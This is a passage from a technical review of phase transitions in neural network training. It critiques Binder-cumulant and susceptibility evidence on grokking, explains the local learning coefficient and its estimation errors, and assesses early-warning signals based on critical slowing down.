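The two sweeps gave conflicting evidence about the kind of transition. A discontinuous transition typically makes the Binder cumulant dip below zero. Bi and colleagues extrapolated its lowest value to infinitely large $p$ and got 0.00 ± 0.16 from the first sweep, which fits a continuous transition better. The second sweep gave −0.67 ± 0.11, because the minimum had turned negative at the two largest primes. But the distributions of $m$ across seeds had only one peak, rather than the two typical of a discontinuous transition. Estimates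 of $1/\nu$, the exponent that sets how fast the transition narrows as $p$ grows, ranged from 0.5 to 3.0, too widely to settle the question. Bi and colleagues conclude that the kind of transition is unresolved.

### What a negative cumulant means

Suppose $m$ is 1 in a share $q$ of the runs and 0 in the rest. Both $\langle m^2\rangle$ and $\langle m^4\rangle$ are then equal to $q$, so

$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{3q} .$$

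$U$ is 0.33 at $q = 0.5$ and −2.33 at $q = 0.1$, and is negative whenever fewer than a third of the runs are in the upper state. In a discontinuous transition, $q$ goes from 0 to 1 as the control parameter changes, so $U$ should dip. But the formula doesn't depend on why a tenth of the runs are different. If every run will eventually generalise but only a tenth have by the last step, as in the snapshot example above, $U$ is also −2.33.

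The cumulant also depends on the zero point of $m$. If we add 1 to every value, so that a tenth of the runs have $m = 2$ and the rest have $m = 1$, $U$ changes from −2.33 to +0.51, although the runs are the same. A magnet has a natural zero, the state in which its atoms point in random directions. The head–tail contrast is zero when the five strongest directions carry half the variance, a point that has no special meaning for grokking.

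Bi and colleagues describe their order parameter as positive and asymmetric, so they use the cumulant mainly to find crossings. They argue that crossings can still occur despite the asymmetry, but this is true only if all of $m$ follows the scaling form. A constant background in $m$ doesn't shrink with system size, so it wouldn't cancel in the ratio.

For an order parameter with two positive values, one $r$ times as large as the other, the lowest value of $U$ over all possible shares of runs is

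$$U_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1}{12}\left(r + \frac{1}{r}\right)^2 .$$

This is negative only if $r$ exceeds about 3.15. A minimum of −0.67 requires $r \approx 4.2$, and $U$ is that low only when about 5% of the runs, two or three out of 50, are in the upper state. To look for two clusters, Bi and colleagues used a smoothed histogram and a test that required a wide gap with balanced numbers of runs on either side. A cluster of two or three runs would fail that test. The single-peaked distributions therefore don't rule out a discontinuous transition, but two or three outlying runs aren't good evidence for one either.

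The negative values are also hard to reconcile with their plot of the transition region, where the averages of $m$ over seeds appear to lie between about 6 and 11. If the individual runs were in that range too, $U$ couldn't fall below 0.53. Either some runs were far outside it or the calculation subtracted the mean from $m$ first.

The network of Park and colleagues shows that a negative cumulant is compatible with a continuous transition. Below the critical step size, the strongest direction in the weights is random, and its squared overlap with the pattern is usually tiny but occasionally much larger. For a large matrix, this skewed distribution gives

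$$U = 1 - \frac{105}{27} \approx -2.9 .$$

Subtracting the mean before computing the moments would remove the dependence on the zero point. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley, 2026) uses such a centred ratio, which equals 3 for a normal distribution whatever its mean. Skewed distributions and late runs would still affect the ratio.

### Does the peak really keep growing?

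The comparison that counts against a crossover tests only one kind, the curve $1 - e^{-bp}$, which grows at most in proportion to $p$ and then levels off. If the peak instead grew faster than $p$ between 149 and 397 and levelled off at 1,000, that would also be a crossover, but the comparison would still favour the power law. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a simple saturating alternative and not every possible one. The second sweep also had only six primes, the largest of which was 2.7 times the smallest.

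Pan and colleagues show how easily rival formulas can fit the same data. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then switched off a random share of neurons during testing, which is called dropout. Training on more examples lowered the test loss when dropout was light and raised it when dropout was heavy. In one series, the curves for 10,000 to 60,000 training examples crossed at a dropout rate of about 0.60. A formula for an ordinary continuous transition collapsed these curves onto one, and so did a formula for a more exotic transition whose width shrinks only with the logarithm of the size. The second formula fitted better on average.

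The definition of susceptibility in the grokking experiment is also a problem. Bi and colleagues multiplied the variance of $m$ by the number of seeds, 50, instead of the system size $N$. They correctly point out that a constant factor can't affect whether the peak grows. But if $m$ is an average over units, its variance at the peak stays constant with system size in a discontinuous transition and shrinks in a continuous one, so the susceptibility grows only because of the factor $N$. A variance that itself grows with $p$ fits neither kind of transition.

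A likely reason is that the head–tail contrast is a logarithm with no practical upper limit, and it reaches higher values at larger primes. If the gap between the memorising and generalising states widens with $p$, the variance across seeds grows even if the runs divide between the states in the same proportions. Dividing the variance by the square of that gap would remove this effect. Without this correction, the growth of the peak is weaker evidence than the AIC differences suggest, and we can't use its exponent to identify the kind of transition.

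### What counts as size in a neural network

Bi and colleagues rejected width, depth and the number of weights as measures of size because changing them changes the model. Using $p$ avoids this, but their network keeps the same 128 internal dimensions as $p$ increases and the task grows, so the results at very large primes might reflect a lack of capacity.

Pan and colleagues instead used the number of training examples as the system size. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, used the number of weights, from 81 to 2,001. Wang's networks learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Wang trained and tested them on all four possible examples, so the sudden improvement wasn't delayed generalisation. Wang measured how far disturbances of the gradient spread in cascades. The largest cascade grew as the number of weights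 to the power 0.90 before the improvement and 1.20 after it. These exponents describe a change during training, while Bi and colleagues study how the final state depends on the amount of data.

The choice of size measure can also move the threshold. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), networks of width five began to succeed at a data-to-dimension ratio of about 3.5 across several input dimensions. The threshold changed as the networks got wider, and the simulations could not show whether it would settle at a fixed value. Curves that cross at the same point as one measure of size varies therefore may not do so when another measure varies.

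### Differences between seeds and the step limit

The equation linking fluctuations to response applies to a system that keeps moving among its possible states, but the spread between finished training runs also includes lasting differences caused by their starting weights. (The section on critical slowing down covers the variance over time within one run, which is a separate signal.) A direct test would be to change weight decay slightly, measure how much the average of $m$ changes, and check whether this response peaks where the spread between seeds does.

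Differences in timing alone can produce a peak in the variance between training runs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, trained 30 two-layer networks on addition modulo 97 and tracked the sum of the squared weights. They treat the training epoch as a kind of inverse temperature. The variance of this sum between runs peaked at epoch 118, and average test accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145. If all runs follow the same curve but some are a few epochs ahead, the variance peaks where the curve is steepest, whether or not there is a transition.

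Chen and colleagues also trained 350 networks on seven values of $p$. The spread in the time to reach 50% test accuracy, relative to the average time, fell by about 40% with each doubling of $p$. They interpret this as the narrowing expected at a transition. The drop could also come from ordinary averaging, since a larger $p$ gives each network more examples.

Either way, this narrowing suggests another explanation for the sharp threshold found by Bi and colleagues. Their runs ended after at most 40,000 steps, and part of the threshold may come from that limit, as in the original grokking experiments. If the timing of runs varies less as $p$ grows, the share that generalise before the limit will go from none to all over a narrower range of $f$, so the curves would get sharper even if every run eventually generalised. They would cross at a common fraction if the typical time to generalise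 at that fraction didn't depend on $p$.

In the linear network of Park and colleagues, the critical value depends on when training stops. For the settings above, their formula gives a critical step size of 0.457 after one step, 0.26 after two and 0.06 after ten. With any step size between 0 and 1, the network eventually finds the pattern. The transition at each step count is exact, but it separates networks that have found the pattern from those that haven't found it yet. Repeating the second grokking sweep with limits of 20,000 and 80,000 steps would show whether the crossing stays near 0.418 or moves to smaller training fractions as the runs get longer.

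## Jumps in the local learning coefficient

Measuring a fluctuation peak takes hundreds of training runs, but researchers can estimate the *local learning coefficient* (LLC) from a single checkpoint. The LLC describes how fast the volume of weights around a solution with nearly the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. In several small networks, the LLC rises or falls when the network's behaviour changes, so it might reveal transitions that the loss curve does not show.

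### A count of nearly equally good weights

Suppose the weights $w^*$ are at a minimum of the loss $L$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above the minimum. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, this volume usually shrinks as a power of $\epsilon$:

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. In some cases the formula has an extra logarithmic factor. Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced the LLC in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), building on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many different weights produce the same function.

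For a single weight $w$ with loss $w^2$, the loss is below $\epsilon$ in an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. With loss $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. If $\epsilon$ becomes 10,000 times smaller, the first interval shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. A lower LLC therefore means a more degenerate solution, where the weights can vary more with little increase in loss.

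The contributions of independent directions to the LLC add up, so the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^4$ has an LLC of $1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4$. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. If the loss curves upwards in all $d$ directions, the LLC is $d/2$, so it works like half an effective number of weights. The LLC $\lambda$ also measures complexity, because each halving of $\epsilon$ adds about $\lambda$ bits to the description of the weights.

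The LLC measures how quickly the region of low-loss weights shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered, not how steep the loss is. At any given threshold, the loss $100w^2$ confines the weight to an interval ten times shorter than $w^2$ does, but both intervals shrink in proportion to the square root of the threshold, so both losses have an LLC of 1/2.

### Sampling around a checkpoint

Nobody can compute $V(\epsilon)$ directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC from the average loss of weights near the checkpoint:

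$$\hat\lambda = n\beta^*\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big), \qquad \beta^* = \frac{1}{\log n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. The average runs over weights drawn with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta^* L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w - w^*\|^2\Big).$$

Here $\beta^*$ is an inverse temperature, unrelated to the weight-decay strength $\beta$ in the earlier examples, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the samples are pulled toward the checkpoint.

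If we ignore the pull, we can see why this works. The volume of weights whose loss is about $\epsilon$ above the minimum is proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda - 1}$, and each is drawn with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta^*\epsilon}$. The average excess loss is therefore $\lambda/(n\beta^*)$, and multiplying by $n\beta^*$ gives $\lambda$.

The sampling program uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, starting at the checkpoint. At each step it moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the loss on a minibatch, pulls them slightly back towards the checkpoint and adds random noise. Each step takes about as much compute as a training step.

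Deep linear networks can be used to test LLC estimates because mathematicians have worked out their exact coefficients. Lau and colleagues got accurate estimates for networks with up to 100 million weights, including at minima found by SGD. They had no exact value to compare with for ResNet18, an image network, so they relied only on differences between networks. These differences were plausible, with higher learning rates and smaller minibatches leading to lower LLCs and better test accuracy.

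### Why the coefficient should jump

In Bayesian statistics, the probability of a region of weights depends on how well its best weights fit the data and on how much room there is around them. With $n$ examples, only weights whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the region's minimum keep much probability. Their volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of the region's total weight, its free energy, is therefore approximately

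$$F = nL + \lambda \log n,$$

and the region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability.

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.45 and an LLC of 60. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are 569 and 864, so the simpler region is far more probable. With 100,000 examples, the free energies are 50,115 and 45,691, so the more accurate region is. The two are equally probable when $0.05\,n = 50 \log n$, at about 9,100 examples. Around that point, adding about 100 examples lowers the probability of the simpler region from 90% to 10%, and the LLC of a typical sample jumps from 10 to 60.

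This is a discontinuous transition whose control parameter is the dataset size $n$. The formula does not include the training step, and $n$ stays constant during an ordinary training run on a fixed dataset, so any jump in the LLC during such a run needs a further explanation.

In the toy model of superposition with six features and two internal dimensions, the solutions include regular polygons with one corner for each feature that the network represents. The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon (0.0482 against 0.0687) but a higher LLC (8.5 against 7). Chen and colleagues predicted from the free energy that the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon near a dataset size of $n = 600$. When they sampled the posterior at different dataset sizes, the switch occurred between 600 and 700.

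The match is impressive, but the prediction depended on smaller terms that the formula above leaves out. The two main terms alone would put the switch at about 445 examples. This difference matters because nobody knows the smaller terms for a realistic network.

Chen and colleagues never saw a pentagon turn into a hexagon during SGD training, even with 1,000 training examples, enough for the posterior to prefer the hexagon. They note that a barrier or a long distance between two solutions can prevent such a change or make it very rare. In the changes that did occur, the loss dropped as the estimated LLC rose, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". Their analysis suggests that six of the eight such changes they list have a counterpart in the posterior, and is inconclusive for the other two. They started many runs close to a high-loss solution to make these changes easier to observe, so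 the staircases may be less regular in ordinary training.

### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC through the training of two transformers. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned to do linear regression in context. Given example input-output pairs from an unknown linear function, it had to predict the output for a new input.

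They divided each run into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve, where its slope is close to zero, on the idea that a network stays briefly near one solution before it moves towards another. They then looked for other changes within each stage. The table lists the first four stages of each network. They found no significant change in the fifth.

| Network | Steps | LLC falls? | What else changed |
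|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | No | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| Language model | 900–6,500 | No | It learned common longer sequences and began to use token positions |
| Language model | 6,500–8,500 | Yes | Previous-token heads began to form |
| Language model | 8,500–17,000 | No | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | No | It learned the best prediction that ignores the example pairs |
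| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | No | It learned to use the example pairs |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Yes | It got worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights went to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | Yes | The same changes continued and spread to earlier layers |

The first four stages appeared in all five language model seeds, and all five stages appeared in all five regression network seeds. The loss curve alone doesn't clearly show the stage boundaries in the language model. The method's main attraction is that it works without knowing in advance what the network will learn.

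The boundaries depend on the analyst's choices. Hoogland and colleagues list the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of a linear or logarithmic time axis, and how small a slope counts as zero. At a peak or trough of the LLC the slope is zero, so the time axis and the threshold hardly matter. But the LLC of the regression network falls on both sides of step 126,000, so the position of that boundary depends on both. A useful control would be to place boundaries at random and see how often they match the other changes equally well.

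These changes were also arguably too gradual to be called jumps. The language model's shortest stage lasted 900 steps, and the regression network's LLC fell over 280,000 steps. Hoogland and colleagues expected qualitative changes in larger models to be more gradual than those in the toy model of superposition.

The stages in which the local learning coefficient falls don't fit the standard account, in which a network trades simplicity for accuracy. A network can also lower its free energy by becoming simpler at the same loss, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full explanation as an open problem. They suspect that the regression network's outputs became insensitive to many weights once the normalisation weights had gone to zero. They have no clear explanation for the fall in the language model.

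Grokking is a more natural case of simplification because the memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact LLCs for both kinds of solution in small networks with a quadratic nonlinearity, and reports that the estimated LLC tracks the onset of generalisation. If two solutions have equal loss and we ignore the smaller terms, an LLC lower by 5 makes a solution $1{,}000^5 = 10^{15}$ times as probable with 1,000 examples. Under these assumptions, the solution with the lower LLC is more probable at every dataset size, so a switch at a critical size requires a difference in loss or in the smaller terms.

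The opposite change, from a general solution to a memorised one, also occurs. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers on regression problems drawn from a fixed set. When the set was of intermediate size, the networks first approached ridge regression, which also works on new problems, but later specialised in the problems in the set and got worse on others. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training, and report LLC estimates that support this explanation. It treats training time like a growing dataset, which is a plausible analogy but not one that the free-energy formula implies.

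For larger language models, there is more evidence that the LLC measures complexity than that it marks transitions. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) estimated LLCs across the Pythia models and found that they correlated closely with how much the models could be compressed. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extended the estimator to reinforcement learning.

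### Does a jump reveal the kind of transition?

The linear networks from the earlier sections provide a direct test because we can work out their LLCs exactly. Taking the loss to include weight decay, the two-layer example near $w = 0$ has

$$V(w) = \text{constant} + (\beta - s)\,w^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}w^4 .$$

Above the transition ($\beta > s$), the squared term dominates for small $w$ and the LLC is 1/2. At $\beta = s$, that term vanishes and the LLC is 1/4. Below the transition, the minimum moves away from zero, the loss is quadratic around it, and the LLC is 1/2 again. A continuous transition therefore produces a dip in the LLC at a single value of $\beta$.

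The estimator would make this dip look gradual. With 10,000 examples and no pull towards the checkpoint, it would give 0.47 when $\beta$ is 0.1 above the transition, 0.39 when it is 0.03 above, and 0.25 at the transition.

With more neurons, a continuous transition can also change the LLC permanently. Suppose the two-layer network has one input, one output and $h$ hidden neurons, and therefore $2h$ weights. Before the network learns the feature, the loss curves upwards in all $2h$ directions, so the LLC is $h$. Afterwards, the network can spread the feature across its neurons in many equally good ways. These solutions form a sphere with $h - 1$ dimensions, so the loss rises in only the other $h + 1$ directions, and the LLC is $(h+1)/2$. With 15 neurons, the LLC drops from 15 to 8 as the feature appears, although the learned product grows continuously from zero.

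In the three-layer example with a single shared weight, the best product jumps from 0.4 to 0 as $\beta$ rises past 0.295. The loss is quadratic around both solutions, so the LLC is 1/2 on both sides of this discontinuous transition.

A jump in the LLC is neither necessary nor sufficient for a discontinuous transition. The LLC describes the shape of the valley a network is in, so it can't show whether the network crossed into another valley or stayed in one that changed shape. Telling these apart still requires a test for hysteresis.

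### Errors in the estimate

The sampling program can fail in several ways. Hoogland and colleagues show estimates that diverge because the gradient steps are too large, and others that never settle because the steps are too small. If the pull towards the checkpoint is too weak, the samples can drift away to a better solution. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) therefore sets the strength of the pull within a range where small changes don't affect the estimate. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that adapting the step size during sampling gave more accurate estimates in deep linear networks.

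A pull that is too strong causes a less obvious error. For one weight with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}kw^2$, the estimator gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta^* k}{n\beta^* k + \gamma},$$

although the exact LLC is 1/2 for any positive $k$. If $\gamma$ equals $n\beta^*$, the estimate is 0.05 for $k = 0.1$, 0.25 for $k = 1$ and 0.45 for $k = 10$. A valley that only gets steeper can therefore look like one whose LLC is rising.

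Hoogland and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. In the regression network, standard curvature measures often moved in the opposite direction to the LLC and revealed only one of the four boundaries. But those measures mostly reflect the steepest directions, while the pull mostly distorts the LLC estimate in shallow directions, so the explanation remains possible.

The estimate also depends on the temperature. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues calculated $n\beta^*$ from the minibatch size of 100 instead of the number of examples, because the standard setting forces the sampler to take very small steps. This gives $n\beta^* \approx 22$, compared with tens of thousands under the standard formula. An estimate of 20 then means that the sampled weights had a loss about 0.9 nats above the checkpoint's. Such an estimate describes a wide neighbourhood of the checkpoint,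 although the coefficient is defined in the limit of an ever smaller one. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that researchers had barely studied how the temperature affects estimates for transformers.

The most basic problem is that checkpoints in the middle of training are usually not minima, and the LLC is defined only at a minimum. The LLC estimate can be negative if many samples have a lower loss than the checkpoint. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) treats a negative estimate as a sign that the checkpoint isn't a minimum. Chen and colleagues also got negative values for some very degenerate solutions, but the values still ranked the solutions correctly.

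Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training by using a strong enough pull, but they say why this works is an open problem. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* suggests that a checkpoint may be near a minimum of a different loss that covers only the patterns the network has learned so far. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead estimates the volume of nearby weights that keep the network's outputs almost the same, which is well defined at any checkpoint and needs no artificial pull.

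### Does the coefficient move first?

The LLC can serve as a warning only if it changes before the ability appears. Developers of the method have suggested in online discussion that the LLC reveals a transition under way earlier than test performance does, for example in the toy model of superposition. They were unsure whether it would do so early enough to detect a new structure as it begins to form.

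The two-layer network without weight decay shows how an early change could arise. With a feature of strength 1, 10,000 examples, and a pull ten times as strong as $n\beta^*$, the estimate at $w = 0$ is −0.13, because this point is not a minimum. It falls to −0.73 by the time the learned product reaches a thousandth of its final value, about halfway through the plateau and well before the loss drops. This early change occurs only because the checkpoint isn't a minimum. The loss now slopes slightly downhill there, so the samples drift down the slope, and the estimator multiplies the small difference in loss by more than 1,000.

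A change of 0.6 would also be hard to detect in a real network. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression network, repeated estimates at the same checkpoint had a standard deviation of about 4.2. A change would be visible only if many features started growing together or one feature produced a much larger change.

Their method of finding stages isn't designed for prediction either. It fits a smooth curve to the whole run, so the estimate at each step also depends on later checkpoints. A plateau marks the start of a new stage only if the LLC changes again afterwards, which an observer can't know during the plateau.

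*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes the evidence for the LLC as "largely retrospective", because researchers detected the transitions and matched them to known events only after training. According to the survey, nobody had yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

Compute is another obstacle to live monitoring. Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint of the 3-million-weight language model took about 200 hours on one GPU. With fewer samples and a different type of chip, it took about two hours per run. Newer work measures the LLC of individual parts of a network, such as single attention heads. This could reveal small changes that noise would hide in an estimate for the whole network, but an observer would have to monitor many heads or guess which one will matter.

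## Critical slowing down and the conditions for a warning

Researchers have mostly used the LLC in hindsight, but ecologists and climate scientists have worked on ways to warn of abrupt changes before they happen. Most of these methods rely on critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from disturbances as it approaches a transition. The two-layer network showed this slowing, and a lake or an ocean current that is losing its stability should show it too. An *early-warning signal* is a measurement that changes before a transition and that an observer can read without knowing that a transition will follow.

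### Why slow recovery makes fluctuations larger

Let $x_t$ be a small deviation from a stable state at step $t$. Suppose that each step removes a fraction $k$ of the deviation, and that noise adds a random kick $e_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$:

$$x_{t+1} = \varphi\,x_t + e_t, \qquad \varphi = 1 - k .$$

Without noise, the deviation would shrink by a factor of $\varphi$ at every step. With noise, $\varphi$ is also the correlation between successive values, called the *lag-1 autocorrelation*. The variance $v$ stops changing when $v = \varphi^2 v + \sigma^2$, which gives

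$$v = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi^2} .$$

| Recovery rate $k$ | Autocorrelation $\varphi$ | Steps for a disturbance to shrink to about a third | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | $1.3\,\sigma^2$ |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.5 | $5.3\,\sigma^2$ |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 49.5 | $25\,\sigma^2$ |

The kicks are equally strong in all three rows. The variance grows because a system that recovers slowly still carries the effect of many earlier kicks when the next one arrives. The formulas don't depend on what $x$ stands for, and *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) derives the same ones for conversations that break down.

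Near a fold, the recovery rate falls as the square root of the remaining distance. It is still half its initial value when three quarters of the distance is gone, and a tenth when 99% is gone, so much of the slowing comes late. If conditions change steadily, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line, so an observer can estimate when the system will reach the fold by extending that line to zero. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways this can fail. The change in conditions may speed up or reverse, a different direction may become the slowest to recover, or the system may still be too far from the fold for the square-root law to hold.

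### Computing the signals

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, set out the usual procedure and tested it on a simulated population under increasing grazing. The population collapsed at about step 970 of 1,000. They used only the data before the collapse and subtracted a smoothed version of the curve, so that drift in the average would not count as fluctuation. They then computed the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation of the remainder in a 485-step window that moved forward one step at a time.

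Researchers usually use *Kendall's τ* to measure how consistently a signal rises. It is the share of pairs of time points in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower, so a steady rise gives 1 and a steady fall gives −1. The autocorrelation in this example had a τ of 0.94.

Even a stable system will often produce a long, smooth rise, and therefore a high τ, by chance. This happens because neighbouring windows share almost all their data, and a series of 970 steps contains only two separate windows of 485. To allow for this, Dakos and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial series with similar fluctuations but no loss of stability, and checked how often these *surrogates* had an equally high τ. The result depends on the method for generating surrogates, and Du Plessis and colleagues report disagreement about which method is right.

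The window also has to be much longer than the recovery time. For a window of $n$ steps, the relative error of the estimated variance is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\varphi^2}{1-\varphi^2}} .$$

At $\varphi = 0.98$, this is about 100% for 100 steps and 31% for 1,000 steps, so the measurement becomes less precise as the system approaches the transition. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) shows a simulated case in which autocorrelation should rise on average, but one particular series would have led an observer to the wrong prediction. Someone who monitors a single large training run also has only one series and could be misled in the same way.

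### The record outside machine learning

In 2009, Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in a *Nature* review that very different systems might show the same warning signals. Much of the best support comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately pushed a system towards a transition. Dakos and colleagues list cases where variability rose before laboratory populations of zooplankton went extinct and before an induced shift in a lake's food web. They also list slower recovery in chemical reactions, lasers and plankton. Autocorrelation also rose before several abrupt climate changes in the distant past.

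Results from ordinary monitoring data are much worse. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plankton records from nine lakes. They looked for abrupt shifts that also showed two clusters of states and signs of hysteresis, and found them in only four of the 18 plankton groups. Most signals did no better than chance at distinguishing series that led up to such a transition from those that didn't. Rolling-window signals computed from one yearly series at a time were right in only about 29% of cases. EWSNet, a neural network trained to recognise approaching transitions, detected 92% of them in monthly data but correctly identified only 20% of the series without one. With differently scaled training data, it detected 12% of the transitions and correctly identified 77% of the other series.

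A signal can also rise when no transition follows. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* found that variability rose before every well-known financial crash it examined, but also seven times when no crash followed. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identified classes of systems that always show the signals but have no critical transitions.

Warning signals look more reliable than they are when researchers test them only on systems known to have collapsed. Some of those systems may have collapsed by chance, when noise pushed them out of a state that was still stable. Just before such an escape, the system has to move a long way in one direction, which raises both the variance and the autocorrelation. The signal then seems to have predicted the collapse, although the state was not losing stability and nobody could have predicted the collapse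 much earlier. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings named this bias the prosecutor's fallacy, and *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* warns that it can increase the number of false alarms. Studies of neural networks that include only runs in which an ability appeared suddenly could have the same bias.

### Slow change and learned detectors

Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, measured how slowly conditions have to change for warning signals to be useful. They simulated a system approaching a fold and varied the ratio of its response time to the time over which conditions change. Variance and autocorrelation were useful only when this ratio was below about 0.1, even with the best window length. With a poorly chosen window, the ratio sometimes had to be below 0.01.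 At higher ratios, the system lags behind the changing conditions, and there is too little time to collect good statistics.

Clarke and colleagues got better results by comparing many places at one moment. Places that influence each other only weakly act as separate copies of the system, and the variance between them remained somewhat useful up to a ratio of about 1. The method fails when the places are so strongly connected that they fluctuate together. In machine learning, several copies of a checkpoint trained on differently ordered data could serve as the separate places, though this would take extra compute.

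Neural networks can also learn to detect approaching transitions from simulated examples. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* trained networks only on simulated magnets. Researchers score such detectors by the probability that they rate a time series leading to a transition as riskier than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks scored up to 0.94 on a desertification model and 0.97 on a sea-ice model. On abrupt shifts in four large climate models, scores ranged from 0.9 to below 0.5, perhaps because many of those shifts involved no loss of stability.

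Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Early Predictor for the Onset of Critical Transitions in Networked Dynamical Systems*, trained a detector to estimate the value of the control parameter at which a transition occurs. The average error was about 2% of the parameter's range for simulated networks of oscillators, and below 1% for a grazing model with a discontinuous transition. In both cases, the test systems followed the same equations as the training examples, and nobody has equations of that kind for how a language model learns.

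A detector called TipPFN needs less prior knowledge of the system. Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, trained it on about a million artificial examples and tested it on 15 datasets. Its average score was 0.68, compared with 0.57 for the trend in variance, and rose to 0.86 when it also received two example series from the same system. These series helped most when conditions changed too fast for the system to follow. In a model of an Atlantic ocean current, the score was 0.26 without them, much worse than guessing, and 0.91 with them. In machine learning, the example series would be records of earlier training runs in which the same ability appeared or failed to appear.

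### Five premises for a warning during training

Du Plessis and colleagues point out that methods based on critical slowing down rest on assumptions that researchers don't always state. Applied to a training run, the argument for a warning needs five premises:

1. The abrupt change happens because a stable state loses its stability.
2. The network approaches this point slowly compared with the time it takes to recover from a disturbance.
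3. The strength of the noise stays roughly constant.
4. The measured quantity responds to movement in the direction that is losing stability.
5. Enough steps precede the event for the trend to show.

If all five conditions hold, the variance and autocorrelation of the measured quantity should rise before the change. The argument is valid, so its usefulness depends on how often real training runs meet these conditions.

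### Is the change a loss of stability?

In many cases, the network probably isn't in a stable state before the transition. For example, a two-layer linear network without weight decay is never in a stable state during its plateau. With a feature of strength 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the small weight by 1.1, so $\varphi$ is 1.1 and there is no recovery to slow down. This factor stays the same from the start of the plateau until shortly before the loss drops.

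The evidence on hysteresis suggests that grokking on modular arithmetic is also a slow drift rather than the loss of a stable state. A stable state does disappear when an experimenter gradually raises weight decay until a deep linear network loses a feature, but developers of large models rarely do this.

But a stable state could also lose its stability during a run with fixed settings. For example, an induction head is of little use until a previous-token head exists. Until then, weight decay might hold the induction head near zero, but as the previous-token head forms, weight decay might no longer be strong enough to do so. One part of the network would then act as a slowly changing control parameter for another. This is plausible for abilities that need several parts, but it would have to be shown for each ability.

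### Do conditions change slowly enough?

In gradient descent, the recovery rate $k$ along a direction equals the learning rate times the curvature of the loss in that direction. Most training runs change the learning rate, typically raising it during a warm-up and lowering it towards the end. This changes the recovery rate even if the curvature stays the same.

If $k$ is 0.1 and the learning rate falls to a tenth of its value, $k$ falls to 0.01 and the autocorrelation rises from 0.90 to 0.99, as it could before a transition. The variance of the weight, which would also rise before a transition, instead falls from 5.3 to 0.5 times the original $\sigma^2$, because each kick is a tenth as large and the variance of the kicks is therefore a hundredth of what it was. An observer can avoid this false alarm by requiring both signals to rise, or by measuring time by the sum of the learning rates instead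 of the number of steps.

The ratio that Clarke and colleagues studied is also hard to keep small, because some directions recover slowly. If weight decay alone pulls a weight back, with a strength of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, recovery takes about 10,000 steps. For the ratio to stay below 0.1, conditions would have to change over more than 100,000 steps.

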